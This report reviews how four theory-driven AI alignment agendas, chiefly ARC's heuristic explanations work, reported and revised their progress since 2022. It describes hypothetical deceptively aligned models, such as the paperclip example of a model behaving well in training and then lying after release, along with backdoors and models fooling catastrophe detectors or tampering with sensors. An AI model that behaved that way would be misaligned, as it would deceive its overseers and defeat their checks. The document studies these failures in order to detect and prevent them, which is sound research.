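# How four theory-based AI alignment agendas reported their own progress and changed course since 2022

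## The four agendas and how to read their progress reports

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, including in situations where nobody can check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, describes the goal as models that are helpful and honest, and the danger as models that try to manipulate and deceive. Most alignment research is empirical. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour and adjust the training. A smaller group suspects that this will stop working as models become more capable, and wants a theory of what training produces inside a model. Four of that group's agendas have been public long enough to leave a record of their progress: heuristic explanations, natural abstractions, shard theory and developmental interpretability. Each depends on a foundational bet, a claim about neural networks that must be both true and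 usable for the agenda to reach its main goal. Since 2021, the researchers pursuing these agendas have publicly reported their progress and changed course several times.

### Networks, training and deception

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, multiplies and adds them layer by layer, and outputs other numbers. What it computes depends on its parameters, or weights, and the largest models have trillions of them.

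Training sets the parameters. The developer picks a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad and low when they are good. Gradient descent then calculates how to change each parameter slightly to lower the loss. Each step replaces θ, the list of parameters, with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. After many steps the network can translate or play chess, but nobody has written down how it does so. Interpretability researchers try to find out from the weights and from the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes while it runs.

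The loss measures only outputs on the training data, so two networks that work very differently inside can score the same. Deceptive alignment is the worst case, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal for now. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives a deliberately silly example. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it believes instead of what a human would find plausible.) A network learns to predict video, but its goal is to make paperclips. It predicts accurately in training because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After release, it gives wrong answers on purpose to help a robot rebellion that will make more paperclips. Its loss on the training data is as low as an honest predictor's.

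Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, argued in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that alignment might call for a theory. Developers can penalise the bad behaviour they catch, but a model may learn only to avoid getting caught, and training on behaviour alone cannot separate that outcome from learning to behave well. He guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He also gave the main argument against his own project, which is that a researcher might do more good by working to advance existing methods. In the other 70–80% of cases, those methods could work in principle, but people may still apply them badly.

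John Wentworth, who started the natural abstractions agenda, considers theory the main approach, whereas Christiano considers it a backup that can be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely to succeed. In *The Plan*, from late 2021, Wentworth wrote that researchers do not yet understand what they want well enough to recognise a step towards it. As an analogy, he wrote that no amount of work on the range of gliders would get anyone to the moon.

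### The four bets

**Heuristic explanations.** Christiano founded ARC in 2021, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board he has since joined, says he led alignment research at OpenAI for the previous four years. A heuristic explanation is a formal but unproven account, readable by an algorithm, of why a network behaves as it does. Christiano says the agenda depends on two claims, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. He thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than a 50% chance. If the first is false, some behaviours have no good explanation, and ARC loses its hope of a method that works in the worst case. If only the second is false, the explanations exist but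 are too hard to find in practice.

**Natural abstractions.** A natural abstraction is a summary of a system that many different learners would converge on. Wentworth had worked on abstraction for a couple of years, without an organisation behind him, when he published his plan in 2021. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), which he wrote with his collaborator David Lorell, explains the idea with a box of gas. Collisions scramble the molecules' motion so quickly that soon only the energy, the number of particles and the volume help any observer, human or superintelligent, predict anything. Wentworth and Lorell bet that the same holds well beyond gases, so that researchers can find recognisable concepts inside an AI and aim the system at one of them. If they are wrong, there is no reliable way to match human concepts to an AI's, and any translation between them may miss the thing that matters.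 The bet could also hold for physical concepts such as energy but fail for human values. One reader objected, under the 2025 post, that "love" and "humor" may depend on the architecture of the human mind.

**Shard theory.** Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and several colleagues set out this theory in a series of posts in 2022. A shard is a learned influence on decisions, built up by past reinforcement, that becomes active in particular contexts. Turner and Pope bet that reinforcement produces many shards, where others expected a single drive to maximise reward. They also bet that a trainer who knows which experiences build which shards can shape a model's values. If capable models do come to seek reward, which Christiano thinks recent evidence has made more likely, the theory is wrong about the very models that people worry about. Even a correct description of shards would be of little use if trainers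 could not influence which ones form.

**Developmental interpretability.** Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and two colleagues founded Timaeus in October 2023 to study how neural networks develop during training. They use singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. They bet that measuring the shape of the loss around a network during training reveals the stages in which the network acquires its internal structure, and that such measurements remain possible in the largest models. Timaeus's report on 2024 separated three questions: whether the theory describes real networks, whether the techniques scale to frontier models, and whether any of it makes AI safer. If the theory fails to describe real networks, it is still sound mathematics, but only about an idealised learner. Another reader of Wentworth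 and Lorell's 2025 post raised a version of this worry. The basic theory concerns a learner that weighs every possible parameter setting, while gradient descent explores only settings near its current one.

The four agendas' chances of success are linked, so a setback for one could also be a setback for another. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth wrote that he and Christiano had converged on roughly the same problem by early that year. By 2025, he and Lorell thought that singular learning theory, or something like it, was probably a necessary tool for part of their work.

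### Kinds of pivot

A pivot is a change of course, and it matters a good deal what changes.

In a pivot of test case, researchers change the system they study. Wentworth and a colleague tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, and made almost no progress. Wentworth then had more success with a network that generates images. A failure like the first may reflect the choice of example more than a flaw in the idea.

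In a pivot of method, an agenda keeps its central assumptions but changes its research. ARC made one in 2025, when it reorganised its research around beating random sampling at estimating what a network will output. ARC researcher Eric Neyman justified the change in *Competing with sampling* (2025) by saying that the new goal was more concrete than the earlier ones and closer to useful applications. ARC still assumed that explanations exist and that algorithms can find them.

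A pivot of the bet abandons or narrows the claim about networks itself. ARC described one in advance in late 2022, in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. At the time, ARC was trying to distinguish any two clearly different mechanisms behind a behaviour. If that proved impossible in general, it would instead look for, and rely on, some special structure in the difference between good and bad actions.

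Some announced changes fit none of these categories. In 2022 Wentworth stopped treating human values as the only target for an AI and proposed to find out which targets an AI's own concepts can express. He then wrote that this hadn't changed his daily research. He defends this in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* by saying that he works on bottlenecks many plans share, so he loses little if one plan fails. This is a reasonable way to choose problems, but it also makes the agenda harder to refute, because the research can continue after any particular plan fails.

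The useful questions for each agenda are what its proponents promised and by when, what they delivered, what they revised, and what they said would count as failure. Their descriptions of failure are often vague. ARC says on its website that it will work on problems of this kind until it either grows enough to branch out or becomes "more pessimistic about tractability", but outsiders can't observe how pessimistic ARC is. Christiano later gave a condition that an outsider could at least try to check, writing in a comment under *Returning to ARC* that ARC is prepared to drop any method that does not scale as well as training does.

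### What the sources are worth

Almost all the evidence comes from the people doing the work. Wentworth publishes a post around the end of most years, in recent years with Lorell. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) followed the 2022 update and restated the whole plan, and there were further updates for 2024 and 2025. ARC has no regular reporting schedule. Its record consists of blog posts, hiring notices, an interview that its researcher Mark Xu gave to the podcast AXRP (2023), and overviews by individual staff. Jacob Hilton, now its vice-president of research, described the whole programme in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a colleague who says he does not speak for the organisation, updates that overview. Timaeus's report on 2024 is partly a funding update. Shard theory never had an institute to report on it, and the later judgements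 of the people who developed it are scattered across posts and comments on other topics.

All of these researchers grade their own work, sometimes against standards they had not published when the work began. In 2021 Wentworth gave his plan better than even odds of working in time, with a median estimate of 10 to 15 years until human-level AI. A year later he reported that progress was in line with a previously private estimate of eight years for the whole plan. There is no reason to doubt him, but readers could not have held him to an estimate he had not published.

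Many of the reports also serve as job advertisements. Neyman wrote that 2025 had brought ARC's fastest progress since he first interned there in 2022. The same post invites readers to apply for jobs and says that the results are not yet ready for publication. Timaeus described its growth from a budget of $145,000 to about $2.5 million and ended with a call for applicants. *Returning to ARC* advertises two positions but gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, so a recruiting post can be frank about the odds. Still, Christiano's bluntest statement, that ARC cannot yet explain "even \[...\] the simplest networks" to its own standard, appears only in the comments. An admission like that deserves more weight than a claim of good progress from the same person, since it does not help with hiring or funding.

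Former staff provide a partial check on these reports. David Matolcsi, formerly of ARC, published a critical series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, in 2025. Someone who had recently returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the answers to most of Matolcsi's questions had become much clearer, but doubted whether he would find them more comforting. Few outsiders have time to check. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an independent survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time staff work on this agenda.

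Omissions are the hardest part of these reports to interpret. ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and said it expected to reopen, which is consistent with either a stalled agenda or a full staff. Hilton noted that ARC had dropped most of its early approaches to eliciting latent knowledge, but did not explain there what had gone wrong with each. Wentworth mentioned his Game of Life failure in one line of an annual update and had not written up the experiment. Other failures presumably went unreported.

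### Timeline of the main self-assessments

The list includes the opening statements, because later reports measure progress against them. It also includes Matolcsi's outside criticism. ARC's plan is dated November 2022, when Christiano posted it to the Alignment Forum.

| Date | Agenda | Author and title |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Natural abstractions | Wentworth, *The Plan* |
| 2022 | Shard theory | Turner, Pope and colleagues, opening posts |
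| 25 November 2022 | Heuristic explanations | Christiano, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* |
| Late 2022 | Heuristic explanations | ARC, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* |
| Late 2022 | Natural abstractions | Wentworth, *The Plan − 2022 Update* |
| July 2023 | Heuristic explanations | Xu, interview with AXRP |
| 29 December 2023 | Natural abstractions | Wentworth, *The Plan − 2023 Version* |
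| 2024 | Heuristic explanations | Hilton, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* |
| End of 2024 | Natural abstractions | Wentworth and Lorell, 2024 update |
| Early 2025 | Developmental interpretability | Timaeus, report on 2024 |
| 2025 | Heuristic explanations | Matolcsi, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* |
| 2025 | Heuristic explanations | Neyman, *Competing with sampling* |
| End of 2025 | Natural abstractions | Wentworth and Lorell, *The Plan − 2025 Update* |
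| 2026 | Heuristic explanations | ARC staff, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* |
| 2026 | Heuristic explanations | Christiano, *Returning to ARC* |

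## Heuristic explanations, 2022 to 2024: the first plan and what was delivered

ARC built its first plan around the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a diamond sits in a vault full of cameras, and an AI system predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use the predictions to choose how to guard the diamond. But if a thief replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the cameras, the system would correctly predict a picture of a diamond. To do that, it has to predict what the thief will do, so it has information the owner lacks. Asking the system for this information may not help, because a system that has learned to give whatever answer a person would find plausible will say the diamond is safe whether or not it is.

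ARC's original report on the problem covered many possible approaches. By November 2022, ARC had changed its method and moved almost all of its effort to one of these approaches, examining the reasons behind a model's predictions.

### Is the diamond on camera for the usual reason?

ARC calls the new method mechanistic anomaly detection. It begins with a set of trusted examples, in which the diamond appears on camera only because it is there. On these examples the model predicts a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels show the same diamond from every angle and from one moment to the next. The researchers look for an explanation of that pattern in the model's weights. Perhaps the model tracks light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. They then take a new input for which the model again predicts a diamond on camera, and check whether the same explanation accounts for the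 prediction. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The original explanation does not cover that case, so the researchers have reason to be suspicious.

ARC wanted an anomaly detector that flags inputs the model handles in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary, whereas an ordinary detector looks for unusual inputs. This might also catch deceptive alignment. In ARC's paperclip example, the model answers accurately in training and falsely after release, and different mechanisms produce the two kinds of answers. Developers who noticed the change could shut the system down and retrain it on the case that exposed it, unless the first bad action had already done too much damage.

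A real model will predict a safe diamond for many reasons, and tampering may be one of them even in training. ARC proposed to handle this with a threshold, ε, set above the share of training cases that bad reasons could account for. Suppose the diamond looks safe in training because nobody tries to steal it (95% of cases), a guard stops the thief (4.9%) or someone tampers with the cameras (0.1%). The researchers can't tell which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad ones account for less than 1% of cases, so they set ε at 1%. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases could then be the complete set of good ones. The first two reasons together cover 99.9%, so tampering might be bad, and the test flags any new case of it. Without the guard, the other two reasons cover only 95.1%, so the guard must be a good reason, and the test accepts new cases in which a guard stops the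 thief.

ARC acknowledged a weakness that follows from the same arithmetic. If thieves hardly ever appeared in training, successful guarding would also fall below 1%, and the test would treat a clever new defence as tampering. ARC sketched a repair that uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, both sensors read normally for the same reason, that the diamond is still there, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. ARC put most of this work aside until it knew what its explanations would look like.

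### The plan of November 2022

ARC's plan required a formal definition of an explanation, a way to use explanations to detect anomalies, and an algorithm to find explanations. In November 2022, ARC was devoting about a third of its research to the definition and about a third to anomaly detection, and it expected significant progress on both within six months. It considered finding explanations the main technical risk and warned that "there's a good chance that it won't be possible", by this plan or any other. But it expected to devote closer to 30% than 70% of its effort to that problem.

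ARC divided the work this way because once a program can check explanations, finding one becomes a search problem with a clear objective, and the search might run alongside training. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of something it does can be written in 175 billion numbers or fewer, even an exhaustive search for the explanation should take no longer than an exhaustive search for the model.

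Explanations can be much larger than the thing they explain. The rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, but the reason two distant cells tend to come alive one after the other might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC had an answer to this problem for the simplest such patterns, the gliders that travel across the grid. Gliders produce a noticeable correlation only if they often arise by chance, so a search through as many random cells as the model simulates will find them too. ARC conjectured from such cases that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model. It had neither a strong argument for the conjecture in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

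ARC also argued that failure at this step would reveal a problem for everyone. If no efficient method can find the difference between the mechanism behind actions that keep people safe and the mechanism behind actions that fool the sensors, then perhaps none can learn to tell the two kinds of action apart, even from perfectly labelled examples.

It was sensible for ARC to start with definitions, since it is hard to search for something without defining it, but this postponed testing the weaker half of its foundational bet. Researchers could work on definitions for years without learning whether anyone can find explanations in practice. ARC did say that it would be pushed strongly towards empirical work if a decisive solution to alignment were clearly impossible, but it set no date for deciding this and named no test.

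### Guessing by presuming independence

ARC's starting point for a definition was mathematicians' habit of treating events as independent when nothing is known to link them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrated this with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody can prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but if nothing is known to link the two events, a reasonable guess is to multiply their probabilities, which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N.

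This guess can be revised. The same reasoning predicts just as many prime pairs x and x + 1, an estimate that must be corrected once someone notices that one of the two numbers is always even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program, which they called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity. The guess can change when someone adds an argument. In one of their small examples, z₁ and z₂ are independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is to estimate the average of (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂).

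An estimator that tracks only averages assigns 0 to the left bracket and 1 to the right one, so it estimates the product as 0 × 1 = 0. But z₂ appears in both brackets, so they tend to rise and fall together. Their covariance, which measures this tendency, equals the variance of z₂, which is 1. Covariance propagation also tracks covariances, so it adds this 1 and gets 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is exactly right in this case.

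In a longer computation, an argument is a list of the covariances worth tracking, and the estimator treats all the others as zero. A computation with n steps has about n² covariances, so tracking only the important ones saves a great deal of work. Omitting an important one can cause a large error. In another of the paper's examples, a small logic circuit, treating every gate as independent gives an estimated 30/64 chance, or about 47%, of an output of 1. The true chance is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input.

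Christiano and colleagues extended the method to relationships among three or more quantities and called the result cumulant propagation. They also listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimates should add up correctly and never contradict a proof it has been given. They knew of no estimator with all six. Cumulant propagation lacked only consistency with proofs, but it often gave a negative estimate for the average of a square, even though such an average can't be negative. Rounding these estimates up to zero would have lost information, and a simple version of this fix would also have stopped estimates from adding up. They made finding a better algorithm their research priority.

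Random sampling avoids this problem, because it only requires running a circuit on, say, 1,000 random inputs and averaging the outputs. But sampling would give the same answer if the circuit were scrambled beyond recognition without changing its outputs, so it can't show why the average is what it is, which ARC needed to know for anomaly detection.

The 2022 paper also gives early evidence for the other half of ARC's bet, that every pattern has an explanation. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They cautioned against taking the figure too seriously, since they had no formal standard and were judging their own arguments. Number theory may also be an easier case than a trained network, whose weights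 can contain facts taken directly from the data.

### What followed the promises

In November 2022, ARC hoped to publish an improved algorithm "soon". When it advertised for theoretical researchers in June 2023, it listed the faults of cumulant propagation among the problems that new staff could work on, so it had not fixed them by then. ARC's October 2024 list of its most significant published research has nothing between the blog posts of late 2022 and a post of June 2024. It includes neither the improved algorithm nor the larger collection of test problems that Christiano and colleagues had expected to publish.

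ARC did more work during the gap of about a year and a half in its publication list than the list suggests. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), has a chapter that follows up the 2022 paper, and ARC said it did most of the work for one of its October 2024 papers in 2023. Still, ARC had forecast significant progress within six months. Its list shows no publications between the statement of the plan and the middle of 2024, so outsiders could not tell whether progress was slow or just unreported.

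In the June 2023 advertisement, ARC promised an update on progress and a question-and-answer session with staff "over the coming weeks". ARC's later list of publications includes no update from 2023. A question session wouldn't belong on that list, so its absence is little evidence that none took place. Xu did discuss the research on AXRP that July.

ARC was also very small. According to the advertisement, its theory team had three permanent members, Christiano, Xu and Hilton, and up to three temporary ones. ARC expected the hiring pause of January 2024 to end in the second half of the year. (Christiano later left and then returned as executive director, as he announced in *Returning to ARC*.) With so few people, one hard problem or one departure could delay everything, so the missed forecasts are weak evidence against the underlying idea. They are better evidence that ARC underestimated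 how hard the definition would be.

### The output of 2024

ARC published much more in 2024. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Hilton, 2024) described ARC's focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers networks into a form that people can understand, with formal verification, which proves that a program will behave as it should. ARC wanted to keep the automatic checking used in formal verification without requiring certainty.

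Surprise accounting is a way to score an explanation, and Christiano and colleagues had sketched the idea in 2022. Consider a circuit with ten yes-or-no inputs that always outputs 1. It has 1,024 possible inputs, so if the outputs were coin flips, this would be an enormous coincidence. Checking every input proves that the output is always 1, but the check has 1,024 steps, each of which just happened to work, and the mystery is as large as before. A good explanation is short and leaves the behaviour unsurprising. As a rough formula for its quality they gave

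log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|,

where φ is the behaviour, π is the explanation, |π| is its length, and Ẽ(φ, π) is the probability that the estimator assigns to the behaviour after seeing the explanation. They did not think this exact form was right, because some steps of an explanation are more surprising than others. In October 2024, ARC still described surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details.

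ARC also supported work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others on proving how well small models perform. One of these models picks out the largest of several numbers. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation of that model that roughly followed one of the proofs but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' guaranteed minimum did. This showed that giving up certainty can produce a closer estimate, but people had already worked out how the model operates, so it did not test whether an algorithm can find explanations by itself.

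ARC's work on backdoors returned to a task from its 2022 plan. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave on particular inputs and perform normally on all others, much as a deceptive model would. In 2022 ARC had suggested a contest in which a defender commits to a detection method before an attacker plants the backdoor. The defender sees each suspicious input and only has to recognise it as an attack. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which ARC published in 2024, gives a formal definition of backdoors and some theoretical results. The results concern an analogy for deceptive alignment and don't show how well a detector would work on a large trained model.

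Two years after the first paper, ARC was still working out what to require of an estimator. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added another requirement, that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that its estimate will probably turn out too low, it should have given a higher one. Similarly, in ordinary probability, a person's expectation today must equal the average of the expectations they might hold tomorrow.

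Low probability estimation was the most practical of the new directions. The task is to estimate how often a model will produce a very rare output, such as a catastrophic action. If the output is rare enough, sampling won't work, and searching for an input that causes it may not work either. For example, the cryptographic function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces 256 zeros, but Christiano and colleagues calculated that if the outputs behave like independent coin flips, there is about a 63% chance that at least one 256-bit input does. ARC hoped to estimate the risk of a catastrophic output in the same way, without finding an input that triggers it. Developers could then prefer models for which no explanation suggests any catastrophic behavior.

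ARC tested the idea on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and reported the results in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Its method, inspired by heuristic explanations, was more accurate than naive sampling, but methods that search for inputs that produce the rare output did better on these models. ARC pointed out that such a search fails in some theoretical cases, and SHA-256 illustrates why.

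### One diagram, and an objection to its foundation

In October 2024 ARC arranged all of this in a single diagram, with alignment at the top and two problems beneath it: keeping a system's aims intact in unfamiliar situations, and eliciting latent knowledge. These problems depended on low probability estimation and methods for telling mechanisms apart, which in turn depended on heuristic explanations. Where the outcome depended on unknown facts about future systems, ARC assumed the worst so that its methods would not rely on those facts being favorable.

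ARC still had many open problems. It doubted that anyone could explain every aspect of a model, so it needed a way to focus on the parts that matter for catastrophes, a difficulty that David Matolcsi later stressed. It had to keep the search for an explanation from biasing the resulting estimate. It also had to deal with empirical regularities, which are facts that a model learned from data and that have no deeper explanation inside it. For example, a chess program may value a queen at a certain number of pawns simply because that number worked.

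Dmitry Vaintrob, who had come to interpretability from mathematics, commented on the overview. He liked much of the diagram, including the idea of telling mechanisms apart, but objected that ARC had made heuristic explanations the foundation for everything else with only vague arguments for doing so. He compared this to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata, simple grid systems like the Game of Life. Cellular automata can be interesting and even useful to physicists without being the foundation of physics. Similarly, Vaintrob argued, it is useful to know when to treat two parts of a network as independent, but that doesn't mean a theory of independence will settle which interpretation of the network is correct. He also asked ARC to engage more with real models. For instance, it had offered no guess about which independence assumption describes the random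 texture of a cat's fur in an image network.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began the work, and conceded that his reply did not fully answer it. He ranked four versions of ARC's idea from loosest to most specific. He was comfortable defending the loosest, but thought the most specific was probably too specific and that, in hindsight, ARC had focused on it too much. He wrote that ARC's research had been moving towards the looser versions and that he was quite unsure where it should settle. This is among the most informative statements of the period for outsiders, because Hilton admits a mistake that is absent from the published papers.

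Hilton still defended a mathematical approach over one built on stories about what a network's parts do. One reason he gave was that mechanistic interpretability had done very little to beat simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob considered this too strict a test for a young science, because it would have denied Darwin credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops. The test is also awkward for ARC, whose own method for rare outputs had beaten only naive sampling. ARC later made competing with sampling its central goal, under the name "matching sampling principle".

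## Heuristic explanations since 2025: a sharper target, a former researcher's objections and stated odds

Until 2025, ARC could not say how accurate its estimates had to be. Neyman admitted in *Competing with sampling* that ARC had "no particular benchmark" for deciding when its methods were good enough. ARC now uses random sampling as its benchmark and wants an estimate deduced from a network's structure to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

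Neyman also connected the new target to a plan for making models safer. Developers would build a catastrophe detector, a program that classifies each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They would then look for the kinds of input on which the model most often causes catastrophes, and train it to cause fewer. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, which ARC hoped to prevent with mechanistic anomaly detection. Even with a perfect detector, developers would have to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to measure by sampling.

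Neyman's example is a detector that raises the alarm only when three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. Knowing that the conditions are independent makes it enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, which takes about a million runs each. These estimates would be crude, since a million runs produce each condition only about once. Getting each probability right to within about 10% would take some 100 million runs per condition, still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

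### The matching sampling principle

The average of N random runs has an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the network's output. Neyman writes N as 1/ε², so a smaller ε means a more accurate estimate and a longer computation. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs and has an expected squared error of 0.0001 × Var.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can do at least as well. In Neyman's first version, every network architecture M has an estimator G. For every setting θ of the network's parameters there is also an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of θ. Given the explanation and any ε, the estimator must be mechanistic and meet two bounds:

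time ≤ O(Time(M_θ)/ε²)

(G − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)]

Here M_θ(x) is the network's output on a random input x, E means the average over such inputs, and O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of". The bounds are the compute and the expected squared error of estimating that average by running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.

This version is too easy to satisfy. The explanation could simply contain the number E[M_θ(x)], and the estimator could copy it out without using any facts about the network's structure. Neyman's repair is to give the network a second input, a context c. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone draws c at random, and the estimator must then predict the average output over x for that particular c. The time limit stays the same, and the error bound becomes an average over contexts:

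E_c[(G − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, so a list of answers would not fit into an explanation the size of the network. The bound can't hold for every context, though. A context might encode a complicated program, and an explanation written before the context is chosen cannot describe that program's structure.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Mike Winer's 2026 overview for ARC gives a working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. He illustrates it with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 1,000 of the numbers are checked, and 520 are even and 480 odd by this count, for a total score of 40. Sampling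 puts the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might start by presuming that the scores behave like independent coin flips. The checked numbers then give no information about the others, whose expected total is 0, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The estimator may still pick the 1,000 numbers at random, because the rule only forbids generalising from them.

This estimate could be very bad if the presumption of independence is wrong. ARC answers that such a failure always has a reason, which someone could add to the explanation. This is the no-coincidence principle, a name that comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who has asked why mathematicians often believe statements they cannot prove.

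ARC applies the principle to computations, and Winer gives the example of reversible circuits. A reversible circuit shuffles the 2^N possible strings of N bits, so no two inputs give the same output. If small random circuits behave like random shuffles, the chance that one of them leaves every string unchanged is 1 in (2^N)!, which for five bits is about 1 in 10³⁵. If a circuit does leave every string unchanged, the principle implies that something in its structure explains why. For example, the second half of the circuit might undo the first half step by step.

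Neyman uses an example to show why knowing the structure could be enough to match sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple argument predicts 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The difference might arise because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which an explanation can show without any runs. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Because that figure is pure chance, the explanation can only identify which bits matter, and the estimator has to try the combinations.

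With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would do slightly better than sampling in the second case. ARC therefore conjectures only that an estimator can match sampling. Neyman expects that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure, but the conjecture does not guarantee this.

The principle as stated also leaves open how to find the explanation. Neyman's "train and explain" version addresses this by requiring that every training algorithm have an explaining algorithm that runs alongside it, sees the same random choices and takes at most a constant multiple of its time. If finding the explanation took exactly as long as training, developers would pay twice as much for a model, which Neyman considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe. The claim that an explanation exists corresponds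 to the safer half of ARC's foundational bet, and "train and explain" to the riskier half.

### Results on random problems

ARC's first success under the new standard was a geometry problem: estimating the chance that a random direction in n-dimensional space points less than 90 degrees away from all of k other random directions. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer network outputs all zeros. ARC's algorithm adds the k directions one at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the region less than 90 degrees from all those added so far. The algorithm matched sampling both in theory and in practice. ARC extended the approach to related problems, such as the chance that random true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula. It published a post on these more general methods in 2026.

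The next problem was closer to machine learning. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a basic neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then applies a simple function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In late 2025 Neyman reported that ARC had an algorithm for MLPs with random weights, a successful experiment and a sketch of a proof, and hoped to publish within months. ARC kept to this schedule. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May 2026 and gave the algorithm with full proofs.

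The algorithm is a version of cumulant propagation, a method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022 and later found inadequate. Cumulants include averages (first order), variances and covariances (second order), and higher-order terms that measure how far a set of quantities departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and calculates how each layer changes them. Multiplying by the weights changes cumulants in a simple way. The algorithm approximates the function that follows with a polynomial and drops the small terms. At the last layer, this gives an estimate of the average output without running any inputs through the network.

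In a network with n neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, so cutting the approximation short does little harm when the network is wide. But a neuron's own variance does not shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues treat powers of a single neuron's output separately. For instance, when they track only averages and covariances, they calculate each neuron's variance exactly under the bell-curve assumption and approximate only the covariances between different neurons.

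One random run through such a network takes about n² operations per layer, so for a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the basic version of their algorithm matches this running time. A faster version, which stores the higher cumulants in compressed form, takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less. This saving applies when the target error is fairly small, with ε² no larger than about 1/n². The proofs also assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows, and that each layer applies a polynomial instead of ReLU.

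In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the algorithms beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They had a larger advantage for rarer events, which matters for ARC's plan because catastrophes should be rare. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network to imitate a random network of a different width, without feeding it any sample inputs.

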